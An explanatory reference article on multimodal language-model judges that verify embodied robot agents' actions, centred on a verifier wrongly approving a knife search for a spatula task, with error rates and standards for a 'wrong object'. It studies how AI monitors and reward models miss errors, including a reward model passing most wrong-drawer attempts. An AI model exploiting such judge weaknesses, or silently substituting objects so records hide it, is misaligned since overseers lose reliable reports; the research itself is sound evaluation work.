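# When a judge of robot actions accepts the wrong object

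## What does a judge of robot actions do, and what is a false acceptance?

An embodied agent is a program that perceives and acts through a body, either a physical robot or a simulated one in a virtual house. Many recent agents run on multimodal language models, which take in text and images and produce text. One way to catch their mistakes is to have a second language model, called the judge or verifier, check their work. The judge reads an instruction together with the agent's plan, action or outcome, and outputs a verdict on whether the agent got it right.

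Judges also make mistakes. The one covered here is accepting an object that resembles the requested one but is something else. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which its verifier approved a search for a knife when the task called for a spatula.

### A household agent, step by step

An agent starts somewhere in a kitchen with the instruction "Put a clean spatula on the dining table". At each step it receives one image from a camera on its body and outputs one action in words. A good run might go "find a Spatula", "pick up the Spatula", "find a Sink", "put down the object in hand", "turn on the Faucet", "turn off the Faucet", "pick up the Spatula", "find a DiningTable", "put down the object in hand". The agent never sees the whole house at once, so it has to search for things and keep track of what it has already done.

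These are high-level actions. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with low-level actions, which a robot arm can execute directly. A low-level action is typically seven numbers, with three for how far to move, three for how far to rotate and one for opening or closing the gripper. A high-level action such as "find a HandTowel" combines many low-level actions. Singhi and colleagues assume a perfect low-level controller that carries out whatever high-level action the agent picks, so any mistake comes from the agent's choice of action.

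The policy is the model that chooses the robot's actions. It is a probability distribution π(aₜ | I, o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁), which gives the probability of each possible next action aₜ given the instruction I, all the images o so far and all the earlier actions a. Many policies write a rationale before the action, a few sentences of reasoning about what remains to be done and why this step comes next. Judges often write one too, before the verdict. At this level of description, an action with the wrong object differs from the correct one by a single word. "Find a Knife" is a valid action, and a simulator executes it just as smoothly as "find a Spatula".

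### Before, during and after

A judge can rule on a plan before the agent starts. The judge in *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) receives the instruction, the proposed list of subtasks and the opening camera image, and outputs a yes or no for the whole plan. If the plan wrongly includes "pick up the knife", the error appears in the text the judge reads.

A judge can also rule on a single action just before the robot executes it, as in Singhi and colleagues' work. Their policy samples 16 candidate actions at every step, each with its own rationale. The verifier reads the instruction, the earlier actions, the current image, the candidate action and the policy's rationale for it, then writes its own rationale ending in yes or no. It does this five times per candidate, and the candidate's score is the fraction of yeses. The robot executes the candidate with the highest score, a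 method called best-of-N selection. If "find a Spatula" gets four yeses and "find a Knife" gets five, their scores are 0.8 and 1.0, and the robot looks for a knife.

Finally, a judge can rule on the outcome. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) shows each judge the instruction and a recording of the finished attempt, and asks whether the attempt succeeded. Pacaud and colleagues do something similar for each subtask, with images from before and after it. If the plan was sound, nothing the judge reads mentions a knife, so it has to recognise from the pictures that the object on the table is one.

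A substitution can occur at more than one of these points, and where it occurs affects which test results are relevant. Navasardyan and colleagues restrict their benchmark to execution failures, where the robot attempts a suitable action but it goes wrong. That would include a gripper that reaches for the spatula and lands on the knife beside it, but not a robot that successfully fetches a knife because its plan named a knife instead of the spatula.

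### Who relies on the verdicts

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) divides the uses of verdicts into offline and online. Offline, a judge reviews finished attempts to measure how good an agent is or to select successful attempts as training data for the next version. Online, its output changes what the agent does during the task, by ranking candidate actions (as above) or by sending the agent back to try again. Verdicts can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which make a policy more likely to repeat actions the judge accepted. Navasardyan and colleagues observe that most of these systems treat the verdict as ground truth, and that few of their builders test the judge extensively before using it.

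The alternative is to have a person judge the robot's actions, but this takes a lot of time. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) cites the evaluation of a single robot model, OpenVLA, which took more than 2,500 trial runs at three institutions and over 100 hours of human labour.

The other alternative is a script. This works well in a simulator, which records every object's type, position and state, such as whether it is hot or sliced, so the script can look up the answer. A real kitchen has no such record, and the robot has only camera images and a few readings from its own joints. Engineers have hand-written success rules for one task in one scene, but Pacaud and colleagues report that early rule-based detectors struggle outside the task structures their designers foresaw. Moving the whole evaluation into a simulator is also difficult because friction, cloth and liquids are hard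 to simulate faithfully.

Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced the hand-written rule with a trained model. They collected about 1,000 images of success and failure for each task, which took under ten minutes, and fine-tuned a vision-language model to answer questions like "Is the drawer open?" This judge has one narrow question to answer. The judges in the rest of this reference have a harder job because the instruction and the object it calls for change from one attempt to the next.

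### Oracle checks and the household test suites

Identifying a judge's errors requires a more trustworthy answer to compare with the judge's own. In simulated households, that answer usually comes from an oracle check, a script with access to the simulator's true state. The three test suites that recur in this literature all use oracle checks.

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) is a collection of household tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. Crowdworkers wrote 25,743 English instructions for its 8,055 demonstrations, which span 120 rooms and seven types of task, such as cleaning an object and putting it somewhere.

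Yang and colleagues made the *EB-ALFRED* version to test multimodal language models. It has 300 test tasks in six groups of 50. Its eight kinds of action combine with the objects in a scene to give between 171 and 298 possible actions. The Common Sense group replaces names with descriptions, such as "a receptacle that can keep food fresh for several days" for a refrigerator.

*LangR*, short for Language Rearrangement, comes from Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*. It runs in a different simulator, Habitat 2.0, and the robot's task is to move objects around a house. It has 150,000 training instructions and 1,000 test instructions. Some of the test instructions also use descriptions, such as "round red fruit" for an apple.

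The LangR check shows most plainly how a script decides whether the right object moved. Behind each instruction sits a logical formula, which for "put an apple on the table" is:

∃x : is_type(x, "apple") and on_top(x, "table")

In words, there is some object x whose type is apple and which is on top of the table. The script checks the formula against the simulator's list of objects. If the robot has put a pear there instead, no x satisfies both conditions and the attempt fails, even if the pear looks like an apple. Types form a hierarchy in which apples and pears are both fruits, so the pear would have passed if the instruction and formula had asked for a fruit. ALFRED's check works similarly. For "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", Shridhar and colleagues count a success if, at the end, any potato slice is in the heated state and resting on any counter top.

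Oracle checks depend on the instruction matching the hidden goal, and people have to make sure that it does. Yang and colleagues found ALFRED instructions that said "potato" for tasks whose goal involved a tomato, so an agent that did exactly as told would fail. They corrected these by hand. Andrade and colleagues had to repair similar mismatches in the scripts of a web-browsing benchmark.

These checks also reveal little about individual steps, because they test the final state of the house. An agent that picks up a knife, puts it back and then fetches the spatula can still pass. Singhi and colleagues wanted to know how often a set of two, four or ten sampled candidates included at least one correct action. No oracle for individual actions existed, so they used another language model, OpenAI's o3, as the judge. Error rates for judges of single actions are therefore harder to find than error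 rates for judges of outcomes.

### Counting the errors

A false acceptance is a verdict of "correct" on something that is wrong. It also goes by the name false positive. A false rejection is the reverse, a verdict of "incorrect" on something that is right. Here is how a judge might do on 100 attempts (the numbers are invented):

| | Verdict "correct" | Verdict "incorrect" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
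| **Attempt was right** | 76 | 4 (false rejections) | 80 |
| **Attempt was wrong** | 10 (false acceptances) | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The judge is right about 76 + 10 = 86 of the 100 attempts, so its accuracy is 86%, even though it accepted 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The share of wrong attempts that a judge rejects is its true negative rate, here 10/20 = 50%. The false acceptance rate is one minus that, also 50%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct attempts that it rejects, here 4/80 = 5%.

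Accuracy hides this because most of the attempts were right. A judge that always answered "correct" would score 80% on the same set. So Navasardyan and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right attempts accepted and the share of wrong attempts rejected. The judge in the table gets (95% + 50%)/2 = 72.5%, and the one that always approves gets 50%, the same as a coin flip.

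The consequences also depend on how good the agent is. If the same judge, with the same two error rates, evaluates a weak agent that makes 20 right attempts and 80 wrong ones, it accepts 19 of the right attempts and 40 of the wrong ones. About two thirds of the attempts it approves are wrong, and so is the same share of any training set built from them.

Even the true negative rate is an average over different kinds of failure. Suppose 10 of the 20 wrong attempts in the table were failed grasps and the other 10 were wrong objects. A judge that rejected every failed grasp and accepted every wrong object would produce the same table.

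### Wrong objects and near neighbours

Pacaud and colleagues separate these failures when they build training data for their judge. With the spatula task, the main ones look like this:

- **Wrong object:** a clean knife ends up on the dining table.
- **Wrong place or state:** the spatula ends up in a drawer, or on the table but still dirty.
- **Wrong order:** the agent puts the spatula on the table and only then goes to run the tap.
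- **Failed grasp:** the gripper closes on empty air next to the spatula, or never closes at all.

Choosing the wrong object disturbs less of the rest of a plan than most other errors do. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the simulator can execute a plan and whether the result satisfies the goal. A missing step often fails the first test, because an agent cannot take food out of a fridge that it never opened. But a plan that washes and delivers a knife instead of the requested object can run to the end without an error message. The judge's job is to compare the plan with the instruction, which is the only way to detect the mistake.

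A wrong object should be harder to catch when it is a near neighbour of the requested one, meaning that it belongs to the same broad category. A knife is a near neighbour of a spatula, for example, because both are kitchen utensils. When Singhi and colleagues prompted o3 to invent mistakes for their verifier to learn from, they asked for errors close to the correct action, such as swapping an apple for an orange rather than for a remote control. Household test suites contain many near neighbours. The LangR object list includes a spatula, a knife, a spoon and a fork, along with seven kinds of fruit.

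Benchmarks do not always record how similar the wrong object was to the right one, though. To create a wrong-object plan, Pacaud and colleagues give a language model a list of the objects visible in the scene and have it swap in a different one. Depending on the scene, it could replace a spoon with a fork or with a sponge, and both are labelled "wrong object".

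## What happened when a verifier took a knife for a flipping tool?

The instruction, from an EB-ALFRED task, was "During a cooking session, keep a clean flipping tool on a wooden table." The flipping tool was a spatula, but the instruction never uses that word. The policy proposed searching for a knife, and the verifier approved it. Singhi and colleagues print the policy's output and the verdict in their appendix as an example of a verifier error.

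The verifier made this error even though Singhi and colleagues had fine-tuned it on invented mistakes, including wrong objects. With its help, the average success of one of their policies on EB-ALFRED rose from 44% to 49%.

### The instruction and the plan

A language model probably wrote the phrase "flipping tool". Yang and colleagues created the Common Sense group by using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to reword plainly worded tasks. "Washed lettuce", for example, became "washed leafy green vegetable". The appendix does not list the knife task's group, but its wording follows the same pattern. An agent given such an instruction has to work out that "flipping tool" means "spatula".

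The policy's output has five labelled parts: the task that remains, a plan, a reason for the next step, the next step in words, and the action itself. The first part correctly says that the robot should "locate a suitable flipping utensil", make sure it is clean and leave it on the wooden dining table. The plan, however, begins with "Find a knife", after which the robot is to pick the knife up, take it to a sink, wash it and put it on the table. No sentence connects the flipping utensil to the knife. The reason for the next step is only that the robot must see a knife before it can do anything with one, and the action is "find a Knife".

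The plan is good except for the object, and the same steps would work with a spatula. A "find" action in EB-ALFRED only requires that the object be somewhere in the scene. Yang and colleagues' sample list of findable objects has separate entries for Knife, ButterKnife, Ladle and Spatula, so a policy in such a kitchen could select any of several wrong utensils as easily as the spatula.

### From verdicts to an action

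Singhi and colleagues call their system VeGAS, for Verifier-Guided Action Selection. It uses best-of-N selection, with N = 16 candidate actions at every step and M = 5 verdicts on each. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and the candidate's score is the average. The model that proposes actions and the verifier both sample their outputs at random, so the same action can appear several times with different reasoning, and the five verdicts on one candidate can disagree. The verifier receives the candidate's rationale, the actions the robot took and the images it saw, but not the rationales from earlier steps.

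Writing vᵢⱼ for the j-th verdict on candidate aᵢ, the score and the chosen action a* are:

s(aᵢ) = (1/M) · (vᵢ₁ + vᵢ₂ + … + vᵢM)

a* = argmaxᵢ s(aᵢ)

With five verdicts, a score can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. A step takes 16 calls to the policy and 80 to the verifier, 96 in all. The calls can run in parallel, so the delay grows much more slowly than the number of calls. Singhi and colleagues report that a version with eight candidates, which needs 48 calls, takes about twice as long per step as a single call.

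The verifier judges each candidate separately, which matters in the knife case. Even if one of the other 15 candidates was "find a Spatula", the verifier did not see it alongside "find a Knife" or have to choose the better one. The two actions could be compared only by their scores, after the verifier had judged each one.

The other is that the formula doesn't require a minimum score for a candidate to be chosen. If all 16 candidates were searches for a knife and the verifier rejected each five times, they would all score 0 and the robot would still look for a knife. The verifier can only steer the robot towards a spatula if the policy has proposed looking for one.

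The scoring follows a method for checking answers to maths problems, which Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, developed with one difference. Their verifier also writes several rationales for each candidate, 32 by default. But instead of counting the yeses, they take the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes" after each rationale, and average those:

r(x, y) = (1/K) · Σₖ p(Yes | x, y, rationale k)

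Here x is the problem, y the proposed solution and K the number of rationales. If the model gives "Yes" a 60% probability after a rationale, that rationale adds 0.6 to the sum. In VeGAS it would add 1 or 0, depending on which word the model sampled, so a "Yes" to the knife would have counted the same whether its probability was low or high.

### Reading the verdict

The verifier's rationale is two sentences long. The first is "The instruction asks for any kind of cleaning flipping tool (i.e., a knife)."

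The verifier added the words "any kind of", which is harmless, since any spatula would presumably do. It also misread "clean" as "cleaning", so a condition the tool must be in became the tool's purpose. This may be just a slip, because nothing later in the rationale depends on it.

The verifier put "a knife" in brackets after "i.e.", which means "that is", so it treated a knife as what the instruction meant, rather than as one example of a flipping tool or the best substitute available. It gave no reason for this. One would expect a judge to consider whether a knife is the usual tool for sliding under a pancake or a burger and turning it over, but the rationale doesn't do this, and it never uses the word "spatula".

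In the second sentence, the verifier wrote that "find a Knife" begins the search for "such an object", and called this "a reasonable first step toward accomplishing the goal". This would be right if the instruction had meant a knife, since the robot has to find the object before it can wash it. The second sentence therefore adds no new mistake, because the verifier correctly checked the action against a request that it had already changed in the first sentence to fit the action.

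This kind of check will pass nearly anything. If "fork" replaced "knife" in both the action and the brackets, the argument would be the same.

The obvious source of the verifier's knife is the policy's output, which mentions a knife seven times: three times in the plan, twice in the reason for the next step, once in the step and once in the action. The instruction does not mention one. We cannot tell from the verdict alone whether the verifier followed the policy's reasoning or just the name of the action.

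The verifier accepted the knife as the object that the user wanted, but it could have approved the search for a more defensible reason. Singhi and colleagues' rule is to judge each action by whether it advances the task, even if the agent's reasoning is wrong. In one of their training examples, an agent that should fetch a cleanser plans to fetch a bowl. Its first move, to the kitchen counter, still counts as correct because the cleanser could be there too. Similarly, the search for a knife might have brought the spatula into view, since knives and spatulas tend to lie near each other. That justification would have been debatable because it depends on where things are in a kitchen.

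A verifier's stated reason can be a poor guide to how it reached its verdict. In another case from the same appendix, an agent holding a lettuce in front of an open fridge proposes to close the door. The verifier answered no, which is correct because the lettuce is not in the fridge yet. But the reason it gave was that the lettuce "needs to remain inside to stay fresh", as if it were already there. In the knife case the rationale and the verdict at least agree, so the rationale is decent evidence of what went wrong, but it is not a direct record of the computation that produced the yes.

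### Near neighbours that the verifier rejected

Singhi and colleagues also published rejections, which suggest that this kind of verifier does not accept every object of roughly the right sort. The ladle and strawberry rejections are in the appendix with the knife case, and the armchair and sponge rejections are on the project's web page. The knife, ladle and armchair cases come from EB-ALFRED, and the other two from LangR.

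| Wording in the instruction | Object in the proposed action | What the verifier took the request to mean | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "flipping tool" | Knife | a knife | yes (wrong) |
| "spoon" | Ladle | a spoon | no |
| "large comfortable lounging spot" | Armchair | the sofa | no |
| "sports object" | Sponge | probably a ball | no |
| "purple fruit" | Strawberry | no particular fruit named | no |

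The ladle case is the closest match to the knife case, since in both the policy offered one kitchen utensil in place of another. Its plan had loosened "spoon" to "a spoon-like utensil" and then called for a ladle. The verifier recognized that the two objects were alike but still rejected the ladle: "Although both are eating utensils, a ladle is not the requested object." A ladle is really for serving, but the rejection was still right. The scene also had no ladle, so the search would have failed, but this was not the verifier's reason.

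The ladle was an easier case in one respect. The instruction contains the word "spoon", so the verifier could compare two names and detect the difference. "Flipping tool" is a description, which the verifier had to interpret before it could compare it with the name of an object.

It did manage that with the armchair. The robot was supposed to move a book to the "large comfortable lounging spot", which the policy took to be a lounge chair. The verifier worked out that the phrase referred to the sofa in that room, compared the sofa with the armchair, and said no. This is the step that is missing from the knife verdict. (Whether an armchair is really such a bad answer to that instruction is another matter. Plenty of people lounge in them.)

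The two LangR cases are less informative. A sponge is hardly similar to a ball, and the verifier only had to recognise that it is not sports equipment. The strawberry is similar to the intended fruit, presumably a plum, the obvious purple entry in LangR's object list. But the verifier could reject the strawberry on colour alone, without identifying the intended fruit, and its rationale does not mention that fruit.

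The rejections rule out the two simplest explanations for the knife error. The verifier does not accept every object in the right broad category, since it rejected the ladle and the strawberry. It also does not always fail on descriptions, since it handled three correctly. It could still fail more often on near neighbours or on descriptions than on other things. Four successes that the researchers picked out themselves are weak evidence on either point.

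The cases also differ in when the wrong object appeared. In the knife case, it appeared early in the policy's output and stayed there, so the plan, reason and action all agreed. In three of the other four, it appeared late. The strawberry plan mentions only picking up "fruit", and the word "strawberry" first appears in the action. The ladle plan refers to a "spoon-like utensil" until the action names a ladle. A verifier might catch this kind of mismatch between the plan and the proposed action without interpreting the instruction especially well. The knife plan has no such mismatch after its first line. The armchair case has none either, since the policy's output refers to a lounge chair from the start, yet the verifier rejected it. So a rejection does not require a mismatch, though a mismatch may make rejection more likely, which an experiment could test.

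### What one example leaves open

The knife verdict shows that even a verifier trained to catch wrong objects can accept one, but not how often this happens. The appendix contains five verdicts from actual runs, of which four are correct rejections and one is the knife. Singhi and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate what their verifier does, so one error in five is not an estimate of its error rate. Calculating a false acceptance rate would take a large set of wrong actions, chosen without looking at the verdicts. The knife is a single verdict, while one pass through the 300 tasks of EB-ALFRED could produce as many as 720,000, since the verifier gives 80 verdicts per step and Yang and colleagues allow up to 30 steps per task.

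The example also omits the other four verdicts on the same candidate, which could have changed the result. Two maths examples from Zhang and colleagues show how much a single verdict can leave out. In one, the proposed solution overlooks the word "each" in a question about the price of streaming services. In the other, it makes an algebra mistake while simplifying the equation of a line. In the printed rationales for both, the verifier identifies the mistake and answers "No". Yet the first solution has an average score of 0.0015 and the second 0.438. A reader who saw only the printed verdicts could not tell that the verifier was close to undecided about the second solution.

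The knife could be the reverse of the second case. Suppose the verifier rejected the knife four times out of five on average. The chance of at least one yes among five independent verdicts would still be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. So the printed yes could have come from a candidate that scored 0.2 and lost to a spatula, or from one that all five verdicts accepted, for a score of 1.0.

It is also unknown whether the robot ever touched a knife. The action was only a search, and it would be executed only if it outscored 15 other candidates. A score of 0.8 would lose to a spatula search that scored 1.0, but 0.4 would be enough if every other candidate scored lower. Even if the robot did go to the knife, it could still have recovered, because the policy would sample 16 new candidates at the next step and some of them might have been searches for a spatula. But the history given to both models would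 now include "find a Knife" without the reasoning that led to it, and "pick up the Knife" is a natural next action. Singhi and colleagues do not report how the attempt ended. If it ended with a clean knife on the table and the spatula still in its drawer, the simulator's oracle check would have recorded a failure.

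## When is a different object the wrong object?

An oracle check would fail the knife because its type is not "spatula". But matching types is only one way to define the right object. Someone who asks for a lamp may be satisfied with a floor lamp instead of a desk lamp. Whether a verdict is a false acceptance therefore depends on how the right object is defined.

### Four standards, tested on a spatula

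Most oracle checks require the object to belong to the class in the hidden goal. Looks don't matter within a class, so any of ALFRED's 30 variants of apple counts as an apple. But the classes can be narrow enough that a butter knife doesn't count as a knife.

Jansen (2020), in *Visually-Grounded Planning without Vision*, measured how much this strictness matters. He trained a language model, GPT-2, to turn ALFRED instructions into plans without seeing the house, and scored the plans in two ways. Strict scoring required an object's whole name to match. Permissive scoring required only one word in common, so "lamp" matched "desk lamp". When the model knew the robot's starting location, 53% of its plans were right under strict scoring and 58% under permissive scoring. (Permissive scoring has its own problems, since it would also match a soap bottle with a wine bottle.)

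Under a looser standard, the object only has to belong to the category stated in the instruction, so either an apple or a pear would satisfy a request for fruit.

Another test is whether the object serves the stated use. *Find What You Want* (2023) applies this test in a navigation task, where the robot receives a need, such as "I am thirsty", and has to find an object that satisfies it. Several objects can satisfy the same need, and some of those objects can satisfy other needs too.

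The last standard is whether the person who asked would accept the object. No script can look this up, and a person can be unhappy with a result that passes every other test. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests chat assistants on simulated users, 43.8% of 4,594 conversations that passed the task check still left at least one of the user's needs partly or wholly unmet. That figure doesn't apply to robots fetching utensils, but it shows how often a task check can miss a user's unmet needs.

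When the instruction is "flipping tool" and the hidden goal is a spatula, one possible object is a fish slice, a broad, slotted turner that many people would call a spatula.

| Object | Same class as the goal | Kitchen utensil | Good for flipping food | Acceptable to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another spatula | yes | yes | yes | almost certainly |
| Fish slice | not on a strict reading | yes | yes | very likely |
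| Ladle | no | yes | no | unlikely |
| Knife | no | yes | no | unlikely |

The fish slice is the wrong object only if the class label has to match exactly. A judge can accept the knife only by treating the instruction as a request for any kitchen utensil, which is broader than the actual request.

Knives and spatulas share some uses. Agrawal, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Reasoning and Object Planning for Household Embodied Agents*, used GPT-3.5 and human annotators to work out which of 100 household objects can serve which of 22 uses. Both the knife and the spatula appear under cutting, mixing and breaking. The 22 uses don't include flipping food, which a spatula is made for and a knife does badly.

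### Names, descriptions and open categories

The wording of the instruction affects which standard makes sense. "Spoon" names an object, "flipping tool" describes its use, and "yellow curved fruit", which LangR uses for a banana, describes its appearance. "A sports object" reads as an open category, so any member should be acceptable.

More objects are usually right when the instruction is more general. If the instruction specifies a spatula, only a spatula is right. If it specifies a flipping tool, a fish slice is also right, and perhaps a pair of tongs. If it specifies a kitchen utensil, a ladle or a knife is right too.

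The number of acceptable objects depends on what is in the house. The ball is the only obvious sports object on LangR's list, so "a sports object" has a single right answer there. Singhi and colleagues give another example instruction, to bring "an item that can be used for cutting", and LangR has both a knife and scissors. Agrawal and colleagues' table would add the butter knife, fork, spoon and spatula. There is a weak case for accepting the spatula, because the table records what an object can do rather than what it does well.

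It isn't always clear from the wording whether an instruction means one specific object or anything that fits the description. The script accepts only a spatula as the "flipping tool", but a judge sees only the description and could fairly read it as any tool for flipping. The knife is wrong on either reading. But the armchair that a verifier rejected for "large comfortable lounging spot" is wrong only if the phrase means a sofa, since an armchair is also a place to lounge.

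*IntentionNav* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, IntentionVG, in which picking out the right object became much harder when users described a need instead of naming an object. So the policy may choose the wrong object most often on the same instructions that leave a judge the most room for interpretation.

### Why a floor lamp counts and a wine bottle doesn't

Singhi and colleagues used o3 to invent and label the mistakes in their verifier's training data, so they had to specify in writing some of what counts as a wrong object. Their prompt warns that a different object is not always a mistake: "if a lamp is required, both floorlamp and desklamp are correct." These are separate object types in the simulator, so the rule is more lenient than an exact match of types.

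One of the resulting training examples shows a limit to this leniency. The instruction is "Put a glass vase on a table", and the invented agent searches for a wine bottle, reasoning that one "can double as a vase". o3 labelled the search incorrect, with the explanation that a wine bottle is not the requested vase, even though both are made of glass.

The two cases are consistent because a floor lamp is a kind of lamp, but a wine bottle is not a kind of vase, even if it can be used as one. By the same reasoning, if the word in the instruction is "spatula", a fish slice should pass and a knife should fail.

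This reasoning works for names but is harder to apply to descriptions. Being able to do the job was not enough when the instruction said "vase", but "flipping tool" specifies only the job, so a judge has to consider what the object can do. The prompt has no example like the lamp for this kind of instruction.

The labels do show that merely searching for the wrong object counts as a mistake. o3 labelled the search itself incorrect in the wine-bottle example and in Singhi and colleagues' example of an agent that searches for a baseball bat instead of a tennis racket. By the standard of the verifier's training examples, "find a Knife" was wrong before the robot touched anything.

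### The case for accepting a stand-in

A robot that could use only the exact object requested would be a nuisance in a real kitchen, where the spatula may be in the dishwasher. Roboticists have worked for years on getting robots to improvise. Because a robot can't count on finding the tool it needs, *What Stands-in for a Missing Tool?* (2018) uses 22 scenarios to test a method for choosing a substitute.

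Many of these methods compare the missing tool with the objects at hand. The survey *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2022) describes comparisons of shape, of physical properties such as mass, and of recorded facts about what objects look like and can do. A robot without a scoop might use a mug to scoop beans. *Tool Substitution with Shape and Material Reasoning Using Dual Neural Networks* (2019) also considers material, because a metal cup makes a better hammer than a plastic one. It tests this with 30 real objects and six actions.

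In *Tool Macgyvering* (2019), the robot also tries out the substitute and moves on to the next candidate if it doesn't work. This tests usefulness much better than a judge can by reading the words "find a Knife".

People are flexible about objects too. In *What Object Should I Use?*, Sawatzky, Souri and colleagues (2019) asked annotators which objects in photographs they would use for each of 14 tasks. Five people annotated each task, and an object counted if most of them chose it. For serving wine, the chosen objects were mostly wine glasses and cups, and came from six categories. They came from ten categories for placing flowers and 30 for getting potatoes out of a fire, so using something other than a vase for flowers isn't strange.

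The annotators' choices also depended on what else was in the picture. They chose a table to stand on in one photograph but passed over a table in another, where there was a chair. Sawatzky and colleagues make the same point with wine, for which a beer glass is the wrong choice if there is a wine glass but may be the best choice otherwise. This is a problem for a judge that sees only one camera image, because it can't tell whether a more suitable object, such as a spatula, is in the drawer.

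Two annotators agreed about a given object between 86% and 96% of the time, depending on the task, but these figures include objects that nobody would choose.

Agrawal and colleagues distinguished between what an object can do and whether it suits a particular task. A candle gives off heat, but it's a poor way to heat soup. Scissors cut, but most people wouldn't use them on a cake. Their annotators agreed 89.2% of the time about which uses an object could serve, and 81.0% of the time about which objects suited a given task.

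Suitability was harder for language models too. When PaLM, a Google model, had to pick from five options the one object that could serve a use, it was right 92.7% of the time. When all five could serve the use and it had to pick the suitable one, its accuracy fell to 65.0%. PaLM is long out of date, so these scores are no guide to current judges, but a judge faces the second kind of question when the wrong object is a near neighbour of the right one.

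None of this does much to justify the knife as a substitute for the spatula. The research on substitutes assumes that the usual tool is missing, and the spatula was probably available, since Yang and colleagues revised their instructions and simulator to make sure that the tasks could be completed.

A more general reply is that offering a substitute is different from bringing one without comment. If the robot reports that it can't find a spatula and suggests a fish slice, the person can agree or refuse based on what they want it for, which the robot may not know. If it brings a knife unannounced and a judge marks the task as done, nobody has agreed to the substitution and the record doesn't show that it happened. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their work, which assumes that the robot may use any object in the house, although the owner might want some of them left alone.

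This reply has limits, because people don't want a robot to ask permission before bringing a different spatula. It is strongest when the substitute would change what the person can do with the object, as a knife would. Asking the user is then a sensible alternative to a plain yes or no.

### When the ground truth is wrong

The instruction sometimes refers to a different object from the hidden goal, which this report has so far treated as the correct answer. Jansen examined 100 of his model's failed plans. In 17 of them, the instruction named a different object from the reference plan, such as a watering can instead of a tea pot. The model itself chose the wrong object in only 4. In another 13, the instruction left out part of the task.

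The 17% is a share of failures, not of all instructions. Jansen's model got a little over half of its plans right, so if none of those had mismatches, the share among all instructions would be roughly 7% or 8%. This fits with a test by Shridhar and colleagues, in which five people attempted 100 ALFRED instructions in the simulator and succeeded on 91%. Most of ALFRED's instructions are fine, but wrong names are common enough to matter when the error being measured is a wrong object.

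ALFRED's quality control could easily have missed some wrong object names. At least three crowdworkers watched a video of each demonstration and described it. Other workers then compared three descriptions without seeing the video, and if most of them picked the same one as the odd one out, Shridhar and colleagues had it replaced. This catches a lone worker who wrote "egg" for a potato. But if two workers mistook a tomato for a potato, the correct description would be the odd one out.

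The wine-bottle example may contain a mismatch of this kind. In its explanation, o3 gave the class of the requested vase as "Glassbottle/Vase", so the object in the original demonstration may have been a glass bottle that a crowdworker had called a vase. If so, the right and wrong objects were both glass bottles, and a judge that read only the word "vase" could hardly have identified the right one.

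Other instructions fit more than one object. One EB-ALFRED task asks for "an eating surface that will hold your food" with a spoon in it. That could be a plate or a bowl, but the script accepts only the object type in its goal. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) notes that ALFRED doesn't label ambiguous instructions, so researchers can't easily set them aside.

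Some variation in how people refer to an object is normal. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) gives an example from ALFRED in which three people watched the same video and referred to the same object in different ways. Asking people to be precise doesn't fully solve the problem. For *Naming Objects for Vision-and-Language Manipulation* (2023), volunteers wrote 300 instructions that were each supposed to identify one object, but some were ambiguous. An experienced annotator then guessed which object the volunteer had meant, and that guess became the ground truth.

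These errors can make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose a judge with perfect understanding had read Jansen's 100 failed plans, given only the instructions. It could have approved up to 17 of them because they used the object the instruction named. The scoring would have counted each approval as a false acceptance, giving the judge a false acceptance rate of up to 17%. Yang and colleagues corrected instructions by hand for EB-ALFRED, so the problem should be smaller there.

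## How often do judges pass the wrong object?

The published rates at which judges accept wrong objects vary widely. In one test, the judge built by Pacaud and colleagues accepted 15% of them. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a reward model, which scores attempts so that a policy can learn from them, passed 89% of the attempts in which a robot opened the wrong drawer. The tests differ in the judge, its input and how closely the wrong object resembles the right one, so an average of their rates would not be meaningful.

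### Plans and executed actions

Pacaud and colleagues tested their judge, Guardian, on four sets of robot plans and executed actions, and counted how often it caught each kind of failure. These are the shares that it missed:

| Failure | Accepted in executed actions | Accepted in plans |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 15% | 37% |
| Wrong place or state | 39% | 10% |
| Imprecise grasp or push | 11% | – |
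| Gripper never closes | 14% | – |
| No progress | 4% | – |
| Missing step | – | 14% |
| Steps in the wrong order | – | 12% |
| Contradictory steps | – | 0% |

Guardian was more than twice as likely to miss a wrong object in a plan as in an executed action, and wrong objects were its hardest planning error by a wide margin. It missed wrong places and states more often in executed actions than in plans. Pacaud and colleagues attribute this to what the images show. A picture of the finished action makes it fairly obvious which object moved, while a wrong final position can be subtle. When the judge checks a plan, nothing has moved yet, so it has to infer the correct object from the instruction and the opening image.

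In one published miss, Guardian didn't notice that the plan used the wrong object because it failed to compare the heights of the items in the scene. That is a mistake about what is in the picture, which is different from treating two kinds of utensil as interchangeable. An annotator also reviewed 300 of Guardian's rationales and traced between 68% and 93% of its wrong verdicts, depending on the test set, to a bad description of the images. This count doesn't separate wrong objects from other failures.

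The four test sets contain 2,293 executed actions and 1,170 plans, and roughly half of each are failures. Pacaud and colleagues don't say how many failures are of each kind. If the failed plans were split evenly between the five kinds, about 117 would have a wrong object, and the 37% rate for plans would have a margin of error of about 9 points. The same reasoning gives a margin of about 5 points for the 15% rate for actions. So the difference between the two rates is probably real.

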